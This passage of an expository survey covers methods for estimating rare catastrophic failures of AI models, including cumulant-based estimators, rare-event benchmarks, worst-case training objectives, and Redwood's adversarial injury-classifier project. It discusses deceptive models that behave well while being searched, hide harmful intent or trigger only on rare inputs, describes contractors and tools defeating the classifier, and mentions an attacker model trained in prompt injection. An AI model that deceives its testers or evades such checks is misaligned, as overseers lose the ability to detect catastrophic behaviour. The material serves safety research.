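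The simplest useful choice is a bell curve in many dimensions. It requires a mean for each neuron and a covariance for each pair of neurons, which measures how far the two rise and fall together. The method is called covariance propagation. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, set out a version for multilayer perceptrons (MLPs). These are plain networks in which each layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights, W, and then applies a simple activation function to each resulting number. The steps are:

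1. Start with the means μ and the covariance matrix Σ of the inputs.
2. Apply the weights. The means become Wμ and the covariances become WΣWᵀ, where Wᵀ is W with its rows and columns swapped.
3. For each neuron, calculate the mean and variance that the activation function would produce if its input followed a bell curve.
4. For each pair of neurons, multiply the covariance by the average slope of the activation function at one neuron and by its average slope at the other.
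5. Treat the results as a new bell curve and go on to the next layer.

The second step is exact, but the activation function usually turns a bell curve into something else. ReLU, a common activation function, replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. If its input follows a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, its output has a mean of 0.40 and a variance of 0.34. A bell curve with that mean and variance puts a quarter of its probability below zero, where the output never falls. It also gives an output above 4 a probability of 3.5 × 10^-10. The true probability is 3.2 × 10^-5, about 90,000 times as high.

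Much of this error disappears if the next layer adds up thousands of such outputs, because a sum of many unrelated numbers tends towards a bell curve. But the tail of the sum, where catastrophes are, approaches that shape more slowly than the middle does.

### Features that matter only in the tail

A bell curve takes account of neurons only in pairs. The Center also proposes describing the activations as a sum of features:

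a1 × v1 + a2 × v2 + … + am × vm.

Each v is a fixed direction in activation space, and each a is the strength of that feature on a given input. The strengths vary independently, so the method amounts to looking for a description of the activations in which the presumption of independence is roughly true.

The result resembles a sparse autoencoder, the feature-finding tool mentioned in the previous section. But a sparse autoencoder learns its features from recorded activations, whereas here the developer calculates each layer's features from the distribution at the previous layer. In principle, this calculation can account for an event too rare to appear in any sample.

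In practice, the method may still ignore the event. It chooses the features that minimise the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how badly one distribution approximates another, averaged over all inputs. Suppose the "lethality" feature is active on one input in a billion, and the fitted distribution makes it a billion times rarer. The estimated probability of catastrophe could then be a billion times too low, but the error would add only 10^-9 × log(10^9), or about 2 × 10^-8, to the divergence. An adjustment that improved the fit on ordinary inputs by 0.001 would lower the divergence about 50,000 times as much as correcting this error.

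The Center would like a measure that gives more weight to errors that affect the probability of catastrophe. It calls defining such a measure one of the major open questions for this approach.

### Information lost between layers

An estimator that keeps only a simple description of each layer loses information about how the values were computed. The Center illustrates this with a function h that returns 1 on half of all inputs and 0 on the other half, with no recognisable pattern. One layer of a network receives x and passes on both x and h(x). The next layer calculates h(x) again and outputs 1 if the result equals the h(x) it received. The two values are always equal, so the network always outputs 1.

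If h is complicated enough, the estimator can't express the relation between x and h(x), so it treats the copy as a coin flip and, at the next layer, the recalculated value as a separate coin flip. Two coin flips agree half the time, so it estimates 0.5 when the true probability is 1. If a network made 40 such comparisons with different functions and output 1 only when all of them succeeded, the estimate would be about one in a trillion, while the true probability would still be 1.

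The Center's remedy is to recognize that both layers calculate the same thing. The estimator could then treat h(x) as one coin flip that appears twice, and would get the right answer. This requires describing all the layers together instead of one at a time. The remedy is convincing for an exact copy, but two layers of a trained network might compute the same fact in different ways, which would make the connection much harder to detect.

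### A network that checks its own activations

A single distribution over the activations of all the network's layers either includes combinations that no input could produce or leaves them all out, and the Center argues that both choices fail.

An estimator may predict errors that can never occur if its distribution over activations includes impossible combinations. For example, a network could contain a check that recalculates some of its earlier activations and reports an error if they don't match. The check always passes on real inputs, but the estimator would assign some probability to a mismatch, and therefore to an error.

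If the distribution leaves out the impossible combinations, every combination in it comes from a real input, so the estimate is the exact failure rate on some mixture of real inputs. It can be above zero only if at least one of those inputs fails. The Center imagines drawing a function at random from a collection where half the functions always return 0 and the other half return 1 on exactly one of N inputs. Nobody can efficiently tell which kind they have drawn. A sensible estimate of how often the function returns 1 is 1/(2N). But an estimator restricted to real inputs generally has to return zero, because a higher estimate would require knowing that the function returns 1 on some input.

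The Center concludes that the estimator shouldn't use a distribution over activations. It could instead keep a list of summary figures, such as means and covariances. There might be no single distribution with all of these figures, but that would be acceptable as long as the estimator had detected no specific contradiction between them.

### One cause behind many events

The presumption of independence can make an estimate wrong by many orders of magnitude when many events share a cause. Suppose a formula has 200 clauses, each of which is true if x1 or either of two variables that appear nowhere else is true. Treating the clauses as independent gives a probability of (7/8)^200, or 2.5 × 10^-12, that they are all true. But they are all true whenever x1 is true, so the real probability is just over one half. Each extra clause reduces the estimate by an eighth but barely changes the real probability,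 so the ratio between the two grows exponentially.

Once somebody notices x1, the estimator can easily correct for it by working out the probability separately for x1 true and x1 false and averaging the two. Correcting for many variables that each have a modest influence is much harder, because splitting on 50 of them would create about 10^15 cases. The Center suggests two partial remedies for formulas. One is to group the settings by how many variables are true, which helps if most clauses favor the same value, true or false. The other is to work out a correction for each variable and combine the corrections by linear regression, which reduces the average error but can produce probabilities below 0 or above 1.

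Shared causes are a particular problem for detecting deception. The detector in the previous section flagged an action only if 20 features were active at once, and a model's decision to do harm could activate all 20. Unless the estimator could find that decision in the weights, its estimate would be least accurate for the models that developers most need to catch.

### Why the estimate cannot always be accurate

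No fast estimator is likely to be accurate for every network. A network can be built to evaluate a formula like those above, so accurately estimating how often an arbitrary network outputs 1 is at least as hard as deciding whether any setting of a formula's variables makes it true. That decision problem is NP-complete. Nobody has found a fast general method for any NP-complete problem, and a fast method for one would give a fast method for all of them.

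The Center accepts this and aims only for estimates good enough to reveal deliberate harm. Suppose a model acts catastrophically whenever its input makes a certain logical formula true. If the formula has k clauses of three variables each and was picked at random, the probability of catastrophe, averaged over all the formulas that could have been picked, is exactly (7/8)^k. The true probability for this formula might be zero, but the model need not contain that information either.

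Training might instead have selected this formula because unusually many inputs make it true, in which case (7/8)^k would be far too low. But training would then have used some information about the formula, and an estimator built alongside the model could use it too. The estimate therefore needs to reflect only the information that the model or its training process used, not every mathematical fact about the network.

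A researcher at the Alignment Research Center gives another reason to follow a model through training. Most cryptographers believe that any program can be scrambled so thoroughly that nobody can efficiently learn more from its code than from its inputs and outputs. If a model's weights were scrambled this way, studying them after training would efficiently reveal no more than running the model. An estimator that had recorded each mechanism as it formed would avoid this problem.

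This reply is coherent, but whoever watches the training would have the difficult job of recognising the relevant structure as it appeared and writing it down in a form the estimator could use. The same researcher says the Center has no complete list of the kinds of structure and no good general way to encode them. The approach also doesn't help a developer who has only the finished weights of somebody else's model.

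### The matching sampling principle

In a talk published in October 2025, Hilton presented a conjecture that the Center calls the matching sampling principle: if random sampling can estimate a quantity, some mechanistic algorithm should be able to estimate it just as well. He reasons that any such quantity comes from a mixture of structure and randomness. Sampling doesn't use the structure, so an algorithm that does ought to perform at least as well. However, the algorithm may first need a description of the structure. For example, an estimator may not be able to detect a backdoor in a network, but given a description of the backdoor, it should be able to estimate how often inputs trigger it.

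The Center's full statement concerns a network with weights θ that calculates a number from a context c and a random input x. For every network architecture there should be an estimator G, and for every θ there should be an explanation π, a string of bits not much longer than θ itself. For any tolerance ε above zero, G must then meet three conditions:

- Its running time is at most a constant multiple of the time it takes to run the network 1/ε² times.
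- Its squared error, averaged over random contexts, is at most ε² times the average variance of the network's output over x. This is the error that 1/ε² random samples would give.
- It is mechanistic.

The context is included because without it, π could simply contain the answer. An explanation is little use if nobody can find it, so the Center also has a version in which a second algorithm must produce π while the network trains, taking about as long as the training does.

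The Center has no formal definition of "mechanistic". Roughly, a mechanistic estimate must never rely on the assumption that unexamined behaviour resembles examined behaviour. A researcher at the Center illustrates the rule with the problem of finding the average score of the whole numbers up to 2^30, where a number scores +1 if it has an even number of prime factors and −1 if it has an odd number.

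Suppose 1,000 randomly chosen numbers have a total score of 40. A sampling estimate of the average is 40/1,000, or 0.04. A mechanistic estimator could start from the presumption that the scores are like independent coin flips, with an average of zero. It would then count only the scores it had checked and divide by all 2^30 numbers, which gives 40/2^30, or about 4 × 10^-8. It may choose at random which numbers to check, but it may not treat the rest as similar. If the coin-flip presumption were false, the estimate could be badly wrong, and someone would have to supply an argument explaining why.

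This rule makes sense for a model that may be deceptive, since good behaviour on the tested inputs would prove nothing about its behaviour on other inputs. It is also very demanding. Wu and colleagues point out that, if the conjecture is true, one could estimate how often one chess-playing network beats another without having them play, by reasoning from the rules of chess and the strengths of the networks' strategies.

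Even if the principle is true, matching the accuracy of sampling isn't enough to estimate a very low probability. When a failure has a small probability p, an estimate from n samples has an average squared error of about p/n. An estimator that always answered zero would be useless, but its squared error would be p², which is lower than p/n whenever p is less than 1/n, as it is for catastrophes. The Center hopes that an estimator that could match sampling on every network would do much better than sampling on highly structured networks, including trained ones.

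### Results on random networks

The Center began with networks with random weights because they contain no learned structure that an estimator would need to find. Hilton describes an algorithm that estimates how often all the output neurons of a single ReLU layer are active at once. It goes through the neurons one at a time and updates a polynomial that approximates the distribution. As the budget grew, the algorithm's error fell slightly faster than sampling's. The comparison counted one polynomial term as equal to one sample, although a term takes more computation, so it shows an advantage only for large enough budgets.

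Wu and colleagues then extended the approach to networks with several layers. They estimate a particular network's average output when its inputs follow a bell curve, without running any samples through the network. Covariance propagation tracks means and covariances, which are the first- and second-order cumulants of a distribution. Wu and colleagues' method adds higher-order cumulants. Third-order cumulants measure, among other things, how lopsided a distribution is, and all cumulants from the third order onwards are zero for a bell curve.

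The method works because each neuron in a wide random network adds up many nearly unrelated numbers, so its input roughly follows a bell curve and the higher cumulants are small. With n neurons per layer, tracking cumulants up to order K gives a squared error proportional to 1/n^K, but only if the estimator calculates certain terms more carefully, such as the variance of each neuron. When the researchers left out these refinements, the error stopped shrinking as the networks got wider.

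Wu and colleagues prove that, for a fixed number of layers, their best algorithm needs about n times less computation than sampling to reach the same error. The proof covers only polynomial activation functions, which excludes ReLU, and requires a sufficiently small target error. It also leaves out constant factors, which grow with the number of layers.

The researchers tested the method on ReLU networks with up to 256 neurons per layer and obtained reference values from about 17 billion samples per network. At a width of 256 and with equal computation, the method's squared error was about 1,000 times smaller than that of sampling for networks with two hidden layers, and 10 to 100 times smaller for networks with four. With eight hidden layers, the method did worse than sampling once it tracked fourth-order cumulants. Its error grows with depth, unlike that of sampling. These comparisons measure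 computation in arithmetic operations. In running time, the method still beat sampling at two hidden layers, but its advantage was generally smaller, which the researchers attribute mostly to unoptimised code.

In an experiment on rare events, Wu and colleagues took networks with four hidden layers of width 256 and replaced the last ReLU with a test of whether its input exceeded 3. They then used cumulants up to the third order to estimate how often it did. The estimate took as much computation as running 5,695 random samples.

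For events with a probability of about one in 570,000, the typical error was under 30%. Sampling would have returned zero about 99 times in 100. The method remained better than every alternative tested until the probability fell to nearly one in 57 million. For rarer events, no method did much better than always estimating zero.

The improvement came from using the third cumulant and from calculating it from the weights. One alternative fitted a bell curve to sampled inputs of the final test, much like the Gaussian Logit Difference method in the previous section. Another also used the samples to estimate the third cumulant, which made it more accurate. Calculating the third cumulant from the weights was more accurate still.

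This is good evidence that an estimator can get useful information about rare events from the weights alone. But the event was an unusually high value of a number that varied from input to input, so the number's ordinary spread contained information about the tail. The networks had no hidden mechanism that switched on only in special circumstances. A probability of one in 57 million is also far higher than the 10^-10 in the earlier example of a deceptive model.

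### From random weights to trained ones

Hilton expects trained models to be much harder because an estimator has to find and use the structure that training creates. The Center says that treating a trained network as a random one would give a terrible estimate of how often it behaves catastrophically.

According to Wu and colleagues, Fischer and colleagues trained small models in 2022 on tasks such as recognising handwritten digits, using means and covariances calculated through the layers. Wu and colleagues trained a network of width 8 to imitate a random network of width 16. At each step, they used covariance propagation to estimate how far apart the two networks' outputs were, and adjusted the smaller network to reduce the estimate. It learned well, but slightly less efficiently than with ordinary training on samples. This may be because random sampling errors tend to cancel out over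 many steps, while errors in a calculated estimate can persist.

By late 2025 the Center had also made progress on networks with one very wide hidden layer where only the last layer of weights is trained, but it had not fully solved even this case. Tracking only the low-order cumulants isn't enough, because some choices of weights make the high-order cumulants the largest.

For networks trained throughout, Wu and colleagues suggest dividing the weights into a structured part, which training selected, and a random part, to which the existing methods would apply. They leave the details to future work. The Alignment Research Center has also launched a public contest with the competition platform AIcrowd to improve its algorithms, but this too concerns random networks. A researcher at the center writes that finding good small examples of how to use learned structure would be a major success,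 and that continued failure to find them would be "a huge red flag".

### What the estimator must be able to follow

Even an estimator that handled trained networks would need a suitable description of D. In the experiments above, D is a bell curve, but nobody has a formula for real users' queries. Samples can help if the developer knows the general form of the distribution. For example, if the inputs follow a bell curve with an unknown mean, the developer can estimate the mean from T samples and then calculate the model's average output from its weights. According to the same researcher, this is more accurate than running the model on the same samples and averaging the results. For real queries, the developer would need a formal model of how people write.

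The estimator must also be able to follow a distribution through the detector C. This is easy if C is a simple formula applied to the model's output, such as a test of whether a number exceeds 3, because the estimator can treat it as one more activation function. It is much harder if C is a trusted model that reasons at length. When a listener raised the complexity of real threats, Hilton agreed that a practical method would have to cover a model that samples its text word by word and perhaps runs Python programs as it does so, a goal he called "scarily ambitious".

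If C is a simulation, as it could be in the chemical plant example, it is a program, so the estimator could in principle follow a distribution through it. If people's judgement defines the catastrophe, the developer must first train a network to imitate that judgement and use the network as C, because a human engineer has no weights to analyse. Any such network will make errors.

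## Testing the estimators against known probabilities

An ordinary test is far too small to check an estimate of one in a billion. But researchers can choose a harmless event to stand in for the failure and run the model billions of times to measure how often the event occurs. They then give an estimator far fewer runs and compare its estimate with the measured frequency.

Wu and Hilton presented a test of this kind at ICLR 2025, a machine-learning conference. As in earlier sections, the event is that the model gives its highest score to a particular target token. They used three small transformers, with one, two and four layers, trained on web text and Python code. The inputs were 21 to 34 tokens long and came from eight distributions, including hexadecimal strings, fragments of Python, random English or Spanish words, and a pattern that pairs letters with words ("A for American").

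For each of the 24 pairings of a model with a distribution, they ran the model on 2^32 inputs, about 4.3 billion, and counted how often each token came out on top. They then picked 256 target tokens at random from those with measured probabilities between 10^-9 and 10^-5. (Two pairings had fewer than 256 such tokens, so they used them all.)

Each estimator could run the model roughly 2^16 (65,536) times per token. With that many random inputs, naive sampling has about an even chance of producing a token with a probability of 10^-5 at least once. For a token with a probability of 10^-9, the chance is about one in 15,000.

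### The cost of a wrong estimate

Squared error is a poor way to score such estimates. If the truth is 10^-9 and the estimate is 10^-6, the estimate is 1,000 times too high, but its squared error is about the same as for an estimate that misses a truth of 10^-5 by only 10%. Wu and Hilton instead used the Itakura–Saito loss. For a true probability p and an estimate q, it is

p/q − ln(p/q) − 1.

The loss depends only on the ratio of the estimate to the true probability, and it is zero when the two are equal. An estimate 100 times too low has a loss of 100 − 4.6 − 1, or about 94, while an estimate 100 times too high has a loss of 0.01 + 4.6 − 1, or about 3.6. For errors of a factor of ten, the losses are 6.7 and 1.4.

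The loss is also a "proper scoring rule", which means that an uncertain forecaster does best by reporting the average of the probabilities they consider possible. A forecaster who thinks p is equally likely to be 10^-5 or 10^-9 minimises the expected Itakura–Saito loss by reporting the average, about 5 × 10^-6. Squared error on a logarithmic scale, which is not a proper scoring rule, would favour 10^-7, which is 50 times too low for working out how many failures to expect.

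An estimate of zero has an infinite loss, and several of the methods often return zero. Wu and Hilton therefore calibrated the estimates before scoring them. They replaced each raw estimate x with

a × x^c + b,

and chose a, b and c to make the loss as small as possible, with a separate fit for each method and input distribution. The constant b replaces the zeros, while a and c correct consistent errors. To avoid fitting the numbers to the token they were scoring, they left that token out of the fit.

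Calibration makes the methods comparable, but it hides some of their errors. For example, an estimator that was always exactly 1,000 times too high would get a perfect score. Calibration also requires the true probabilities of other rare events, which a developer wouldn't have. The scores therefore measure how closely an estimator's results match the true probabilities after correction, and don't show whether its raw estimates are trustworthy.

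### The ranking with calibration

The table gives the average loss over the eight distributions. The last row shows the loss from the best constant estimate. Wu and Hilton treat this as the score of naive sampling, because naive sampling would nearly always return zero and calibration would turn every zero into the same number.

| Method | 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| ITGIS (importance sampling) | 1.37 | 1.70 | 1.92 |
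| MHIS (importance sampling) | 1.55 | 1.65 | 1.48 |
| Quadratic Logit Decomposition | 1.70 | 2.09 | 2.16 |
| Gaussian Logit Difference | 2.36 | 2.50 | 2.48 |
| Best constant | 2.49 | 2.59 | 2.62 |

On average, both methods that search for inputs beat Quadratic Logit Decomposition (QLD), which recombines parts of recorded activations. Gaussian Logit Difference, which fits a bell curve to a single number, is barely better than a constant estimate.

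Wu and Hilton also scored the methods by squared error on a logarithmic scale, with a separate calibration, and found the same overall pattern. On the four-layer model, the typical error was a factor of about 5 for MHIS, 7 for ITGIS, 9 for QLD, 12 for Gaussian Logit Difference and 14 for a constant estimate. MHIS is clearly useful, but even after calibration its typical error was still about a third of the constant's.

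Wu and Hilton think MHIS overtakes ITGIS on larger models because larger models respond more to combinations of tokens, which ITGIS ignores. The ranking also depends on the inputs. For the letter-and-word pattern on the four-layer model, MHIS had a loss of 0.55 and ITGIS had 2.30. On Spanish words, QLD beat MHIS at all three model sizes and had the lowest loss of any method on the one-layer model. No method did well on hexadecimal strings with the four-layer model, where the best loss was 2.08, compared with 2.48 for the constant.

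When Wu and Hilton gave QLD many more samples, its accuracy improved for a while but then levelled off below that of the importance-sampling methods. Because extra samples remove random error, Wu and Hilton attribute the remaining error to QLD's assumption that the two parts of an activation are independent.

The results may understate importance sampling's lead. ARC acknowledges that more advanced sampling methods, such as twisted sequential Monte Carlo, might have beaten both ITGIS and MHIS, but it did not try them because it was more interested in methods that need no example of the failure. On the other hand, the budget was set per token. QLD used one set of 65,536 runs for all the target tokens of a pairing, while the importance-sampling methods needed new runs for each token.

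### Scoring estimates of zero

In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu object that calibration uses the very probabilities that a developer is trying to find. They propose a loss that can score raw estimates, including zeros, called the Shifted-Power Bregman loss. In the notation above, with all degrees of rarity weighted equally, it is

p^(α−2) × ∫ (t − p) / (t + ε)^α dt, with t running from p to q.

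The integral adds up a penalty over every value t between the true probability and the estimate. The penalty grows with t's distance from the true probability and is higher when t is close to zero. The factor in front of the integral makes the loss depend almost entirely on the ratio of q to p. The small number ε keeps the loss finite when the estimate is zero.

The parameter α sets how heavily the loss penalises underestimates relative to overestimates. At α = 1.5 it penalises them equally, so an estimate 100 times too low and one 100 times too high each have a loss of about 16. Higher values penalise underestimates more. At α = 2 with ε = 0, the formula is the Itakura–Saito loss.

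Parulekar and Liu used the same models, distributions and range of probabilities as Wu and Hilton. They added their own method, GA-AMLS, which moves activations towards the failure in stages. They also made QLD more accurate by correcting an error in its public code. The table gives the average losses without calibration. The losses for the two values of α are on different scales, so the left and right halves of the table are not comparable.

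| Method | α = 1.5, 1 layer | α = 1.5, 2 layers | α = 1.5, 4 layers | α = 2, 1 layer | α = 2, 2 layers | α = 2, 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GA-AMLS | 17 | 51 | 28 | 670 | 20,500 | 4,547 |
| QLD | 67 | 54 | 47 | 7.9 | 2,017 | 857 |
| ITGIS | 225 | 443 | 707 | 83,800 | 338,000 | 538,000 |
| MHIS | 456 | 453 | 380 | 312,000 | 285,000 | 279,000 |

With equal costs, GA-AMLS has the lowest loss on the one-layer and four-layer models and nearly ties with QLD on the two-layer model. It does not clearly beat QLD there because it badly underestimated the probabilities of some tokens in the hexadecimal strings. Over the other seven distributions, its average loss on the two-layer model is 19, compared with 52 for QLD.

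When underestimates are penalized more heavily than overestimates, QLD scores best at every size. Its estimates tend to be too high, which is penalized only lightly at α = 2. GA-AMLS is closer to the true probabilities on average, but its errors vary more from token to token, and a few severe underestimates dominate its score. Parulekar and Liu conclude that the choice of estimator should depend on the purpose. An auditor checking for catastrophic risks might prefer overestimates, while a developer who has to investigate every alarm might prefer GA-AMLS.

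A larger reversal is that the importance-sampling methods, which came first in Wu and Hilton's test, come last here. They often find no input that produces the target token, and then they return zero. At α = 1.5, the penalty for a zero is about 30 if the true probability is 10^-9 and about 3,400 if it is 10^-5. At α = 2, the penalty at 10^-5 is about 30 million. These penalties depend heavily on the choice of ε. They are fair if someone takes the zero literally, but a sensible developer would interpret it as "too rare for this search to find". Calibration made a similar adjustment, but it used the true probabilities to do so.

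The new scores also show how inaccurate the raw estimates are. Every true value lies between 10^-9 and 10^-5, so always guessing 10^-7 would never be wrong by more than a factor of 100, and the average loss at α = 1.5 could not exceed 16.2. The lowest average in the table is 17. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because the guesser has to know the range in advance and a few huge errors can dominate an average. Still, it shows that the estimators beat a constant in Wu and Hilton's test only with calibration. The raw estimates contain information about which tokens are rarer, but they are often unreliable as probabilities.

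Repeating an estimate would not have revealed these errors. Parulekar and Liu ran GA-AMLS and QLD five times on each of 264 tokens. The five results usually agreed closely, and differences between runs accounted for at most 1.2% of the variation in the errors. A developer might therefore trust five nearly identical estimates even if they were all 1,000 times too low.

### Errors in the answer key

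The known probabilities are estimates too. An event with a probability of 10^-9 should occur about 4.3 times in 2^32 samples, so the standard error of its measured probability is about 48% of the true value. At 10^-7, it is about 5%. Sampling error of this size is too small to explain errors of several orders of magnitude, but it can affect close comparisons. When Parulekar and Liu left out the tokens with the fewest occurrences, GA-AMLS no longer beat QLD at every model size, even when both kinds of error were weighted equally.

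Counting becomes impractical for rarer events or larger models. To estimate a probability of 10^-9 with a relative error of 10%, a tester would need about 100 billion runs. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* avoids counting by using an event whose probability can be computed more efficiently, namely that a given token appears anywhere in the model's answer.

The model computes a probability for each possible next token at every step of an answer. The tester adds up the target token's probabilities through the step where it first appears, or through the end of the answer if it never does. If the probabilities in a three-step answer are 2, 5 and 1 in a billion, the total is 8 in a billion. The average total over many random answers tends to the true probability that the token appears, because the token can appear for the first time at only one step. Every answer contributes to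 the estimate even if the token never appears, and the same answers work for every token in the vocabulary. For the rarest events in the study, this method gave standard errors of about 1% on GPT-2 Small and Gemma-2, a model with 2.6 billion parameters.

The paper tested its own importance-sampling method, which adjusts a model's weights to make the event more common, against these known probabilities. For events with probabilities between 10^-9 and 10^-7, the method needed on average less than 1/800 of the computation of naive sampling, including the computation used to adjust the weights. On GPT-2 Small, with 128 samples per estimate and events rarer than 10^-7, the 95th-percentile error across repeated estimates averaged 1.2 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 16.

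These are the strongest results so far for events this rare, but the choice of event makes estimation easier. The method adjusts the weights by raising the target token's probability at each step, and the known probabilities used to check its estimates come from the same step-by-step probabilities. In the chemical plant example, no token's probability would show how close the assistant was to hiding a flaw in the control program. The paper acknowledges that its events were chosen to have an informative guide so that the rest of the problem could be studied.

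Tests with more realistic failures have less reliable reference probabilities. Liu and colleagues include modern large models in their tests and use a learned evaluator to score complete answers, but the reference probability in their story-writing test was estimated from only about 13 failures.

### Failures without an answer key

Wu and Hilton's test is easier than the real problem because it uses single output tokens, independently drawn input tokens and small models. A harmful plan, unlike a single token, has no logit that measures how close an input comes to causing it. Drawing input tokens independently makes the importance sampling weights easy to calculate, and ITGIS requires this independence. Wu and Hilton suggest that a separate generative model could supply more natural inputs, but they did not test this.

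The effect of model size is hard to predict from three models with at most four layers. From the one-layer model to the four-layer model, the calibrated losses of ITGIS and QLD rose, while that of MHIS stayed about the same. Parulekar and Liu say that nobody has tested whether GA-AMLS would behave the same way in a modern model.

Wu and Hilton's test also covers a limited range of probabilities. They could include a token only if it had ranked first at least a few times in 4.3 billion runs. The test therefore contains no impossible events and none with a probability of 10^-20, the figure for a benign model in the earlier example. Parulekar and Liu found that QLD's overestimates grow as events become rarer, which would make a benign model harder to tell from a deceptive one.

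Testers could extend the range by building a model whose probability of failure follows from its design, such as the earlier model that compares the hash of its input with a stored number. This would show whether an estimator can handle that mechanism, but not whether it can handle one that training produced and nobody has noticed.

A developer could also check an estimator on more common failures of the same model, but it may not work equally well on rare ones. In Parulekar and Liu's results for the two-layer model at α = 1.5, QLD had an average loss of 15 and GA-AMLS 89 for tokens more common than about one in two million. For the rarest tokens, those below about one in 200 million, the losses were 108 for QLD and 18 for GA-AMLS. A developer who could measure only the more common tokens would have chosen QLD, the worse method for the rare ones.

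## Adversarial training and worst-case objectives

Ordinary training lowers a model's average loss, so a rare failure has little influence on the training. Developers can instead train for the worst cases, using one of several mathematical definitions of "worst". All of these definitions depend on which cases the developer examines and on whether the loss is high when the model fails.

### Three worst-case objectives

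Write θ for the model's weights and L(θ, x) for its loss on input x. With n training examples, ordinary training minimises the average loss,

(1/n) × Σ L(θ, x).

The strictest alternative minimises the largest loss over a set S of inputs:

max L(θ, x), over all x in S.

Conditional value at risk is less strict and averages the losses on the worst examples. If k is the number of examples in the worst fraction, it is

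(1/k) × (the sum of the k largest losses).

Distributionally robust optimisation looks at whole sources of inputs. The developer chooses several distributions, such as requests in different languages, and minimises the average loss on whichever has the highest:

max E[L(θ, x)] with x drawn from Q, over all the chosen distributions Q.

Suppose a developer has ten requests for control programs, seven in English and three in Spanish. Model A has a loss of 1 on every English request and losses of 1, 3 and 8 on the Spanish ones. Model B has a loss of 3 on all ten. Model C behaves like B, except that it writes a lethal program whenever a request mentions a particular make of pressure sensor. None of the ten requests mentions that make.

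| Objective | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average loss | 1.9 | 3 | 3 |
| Largest loss | 8 | 3 | 3 |
| Average of the worst fifth | 5.5 | 3 | 3 |
| Worse of the two languages | 4 | 3 | 3 |

A scores better than B on average loss, but worse on the three worst-case objectives. None of the four objectives distinguishes B from C, because all four are computed from the same ten losses. Reweighting the examples would not help either, since a request that is not in the data has no weight to increase.

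If the developer added a request that mentions the sensor, and the lethal program had a loss of a million, all three worst-case objectives would rise sharply for C. But if the loss came from a reviewer who saw nothing wrong with the program, C would still get a 3.

Worst-case objectives give a rare failure more weight once it is in the data. A failure with probability p and loss L adds p × L to the average loss, but 100 × p × L to the average of the worst 1%. A percentile of the loss would not give the failure this extra weight. A comment on *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment* places such "quantile-case" measures between the average and the worst case, and notes that engineers widely use them for response times. The time within which a website answers 99% of requests does not depend on how slow the other 1% are, so a catastrophe among them would count no more than a short delay.

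### Search, judge, retrain

The largest loss over every possible input would reflect any catastrophe that the loss recognises. But there are about 10^468 possible inputs of 100 tokens, so nobody can check them all. Adversarial training is the practical substitute:

1. Search for inputs on which the model fails, using people, an algorithm or another language model.
2. Judge which of the results really are failures.
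3. Retrain the model on those failures, along with ordinary examples that keep it useful.
4. Search again, because the retrained model may fail on different inputs.

If the search stops finding failures, there may still be some that are too hard for it to find. If each new kind of failure takes twice as long to find as the one before, users who together search 1,000 times as long as the developer did will find about ten kinds that the developer missed.

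The Alignment Research Center points out that users may come across such failures by accident or search for them with more resources than the developer had. A deceptive model may also detect the search and behave well until it is over. Wu and Hilton, reviewing earlier work, note that training against one kind of search often gives little protection against another.

### An attempt to remove every injury

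*Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022) describes the best-documented early attempt to make a language system extremely reliable in this way. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, ran the project, which Christiano had proposed. The system read three sentences of a story and had to write a fourth without introducing an injury to any character. Injuries in fiction are harmless, but they made a convenient stand-in for a catastrophe because they are easy for people to recognise and hard to define formally.

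A language model trained on fan fiction wrote the sentences. A smaller model, the classifier, scored each sentence by how likely it was to be injurious, and the system discarded those that scored too high. A catastrophic failure was an injurious sentence that the classifier let through.

The researchers first trained the classifier on 166,210 story excerpts that people had labelled. They then attacked it in three rounds and retrained it after each one:

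- Contractors wrote 1,492 examples by hand, trying to describe an injury while keeping the classifier's score below 5%.
- GPT-3 paraphrased the successful examples, which added 12,514 more.
- Contractors wrote another 4,904 examples with a tool that highlighted the words with the most influence on the score and suggested replacements that would lower it.

The researchers set the final system's threshold as low as they could without noticeably harming the stories, discarding any sentence with a score above about 0.2%. The classifier wrongly rejected about a quarter of harmless excerpts, but the system could always try another sentence. Human raters preferred the filtered sentences to unfiltered ones 49.4% of the time, where 50% would mean equal quality.

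Adversarial training made the classifier harder to attack. The average time a contractor needed to find a failure rose from 13 to 26 minutes with the tool and from 20 to 44 minutes without it. This improvement is modest, because if each kind of failure takes twice as long to find as the one before, removing only the easiest kind to find would double the time.

The researchers could not detect any improvement on ordinary excerpts. They collected 100,033 new ones, of which 2,447 were injurious, and the original and final classifiers each missed two of these. The low failure rate was therefore mostly due to the low threshold. The test was also too small to detect a moderate change. Measuring a rate of two misses in 100,000 excerpts to within about 10% would take about 5 million labelled excerpts, and that rate is still thousands of times higher than one in a billion.

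In *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project*, Redwood Research later wrote that the project "fell well short" of its aim and that the tone of the original announcement had been too positive. After the paper came out, a team member used the tool for about 40 minutes to come up with a sentence in which a character's eyes explode and he dies instantly. The classifier gave it a 0.10% chance of being injurious, low enough to pass.

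The team suspects that much of the measured gain came from the classifier learning to recognise signs of the attacks, such as the odd wording that the tool produced. It could then have flagged such text more often without getting better at recognising injuries in general. This is plausible, but the team did not test it directly.

Redwood Research also lists choices that may have made the result worse. The contractors aimed for the lowest score, so they mostly wrote borderline injuries and gave the classifier few blatant ones to learn from. They could reuse the same tricks for a long time because the researchers updated the classifier only once while collecting examples with the tool. The classifier was also too small to learn much from the attacks. At a threshold of 50%, it passed more than 99% of the held-out examples written with the tool, although people had labelled most of them injurious.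 The team therefore does not regard the project as proof that adversarial training cannot work.

The task differed from the problem that motivated it. The classifier could fail because it did not understand a sentence, whereas the catastrophes Redwood fears most, such as hacking a data centre and feeding its operators false data, require great skill. A model capable of such an attack would only have to refrain from it. Redwood considers this a central reason for optimism, because it makes good behaviour easier to learn. However, a skilled model that wanted to cause harm could also hide its intention from the people searching for it.

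### Language models as attackers

Ziegler and colleagues tried to train a language model to attack but did not succeed. By 2026, OpenAI was doing this kind of training on a very large scale. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes an attacking model that learned by playing against several defending models. The attacker mainly practised prompt injection, which means planting instructions in a web page, email or file that an AI agent will read.

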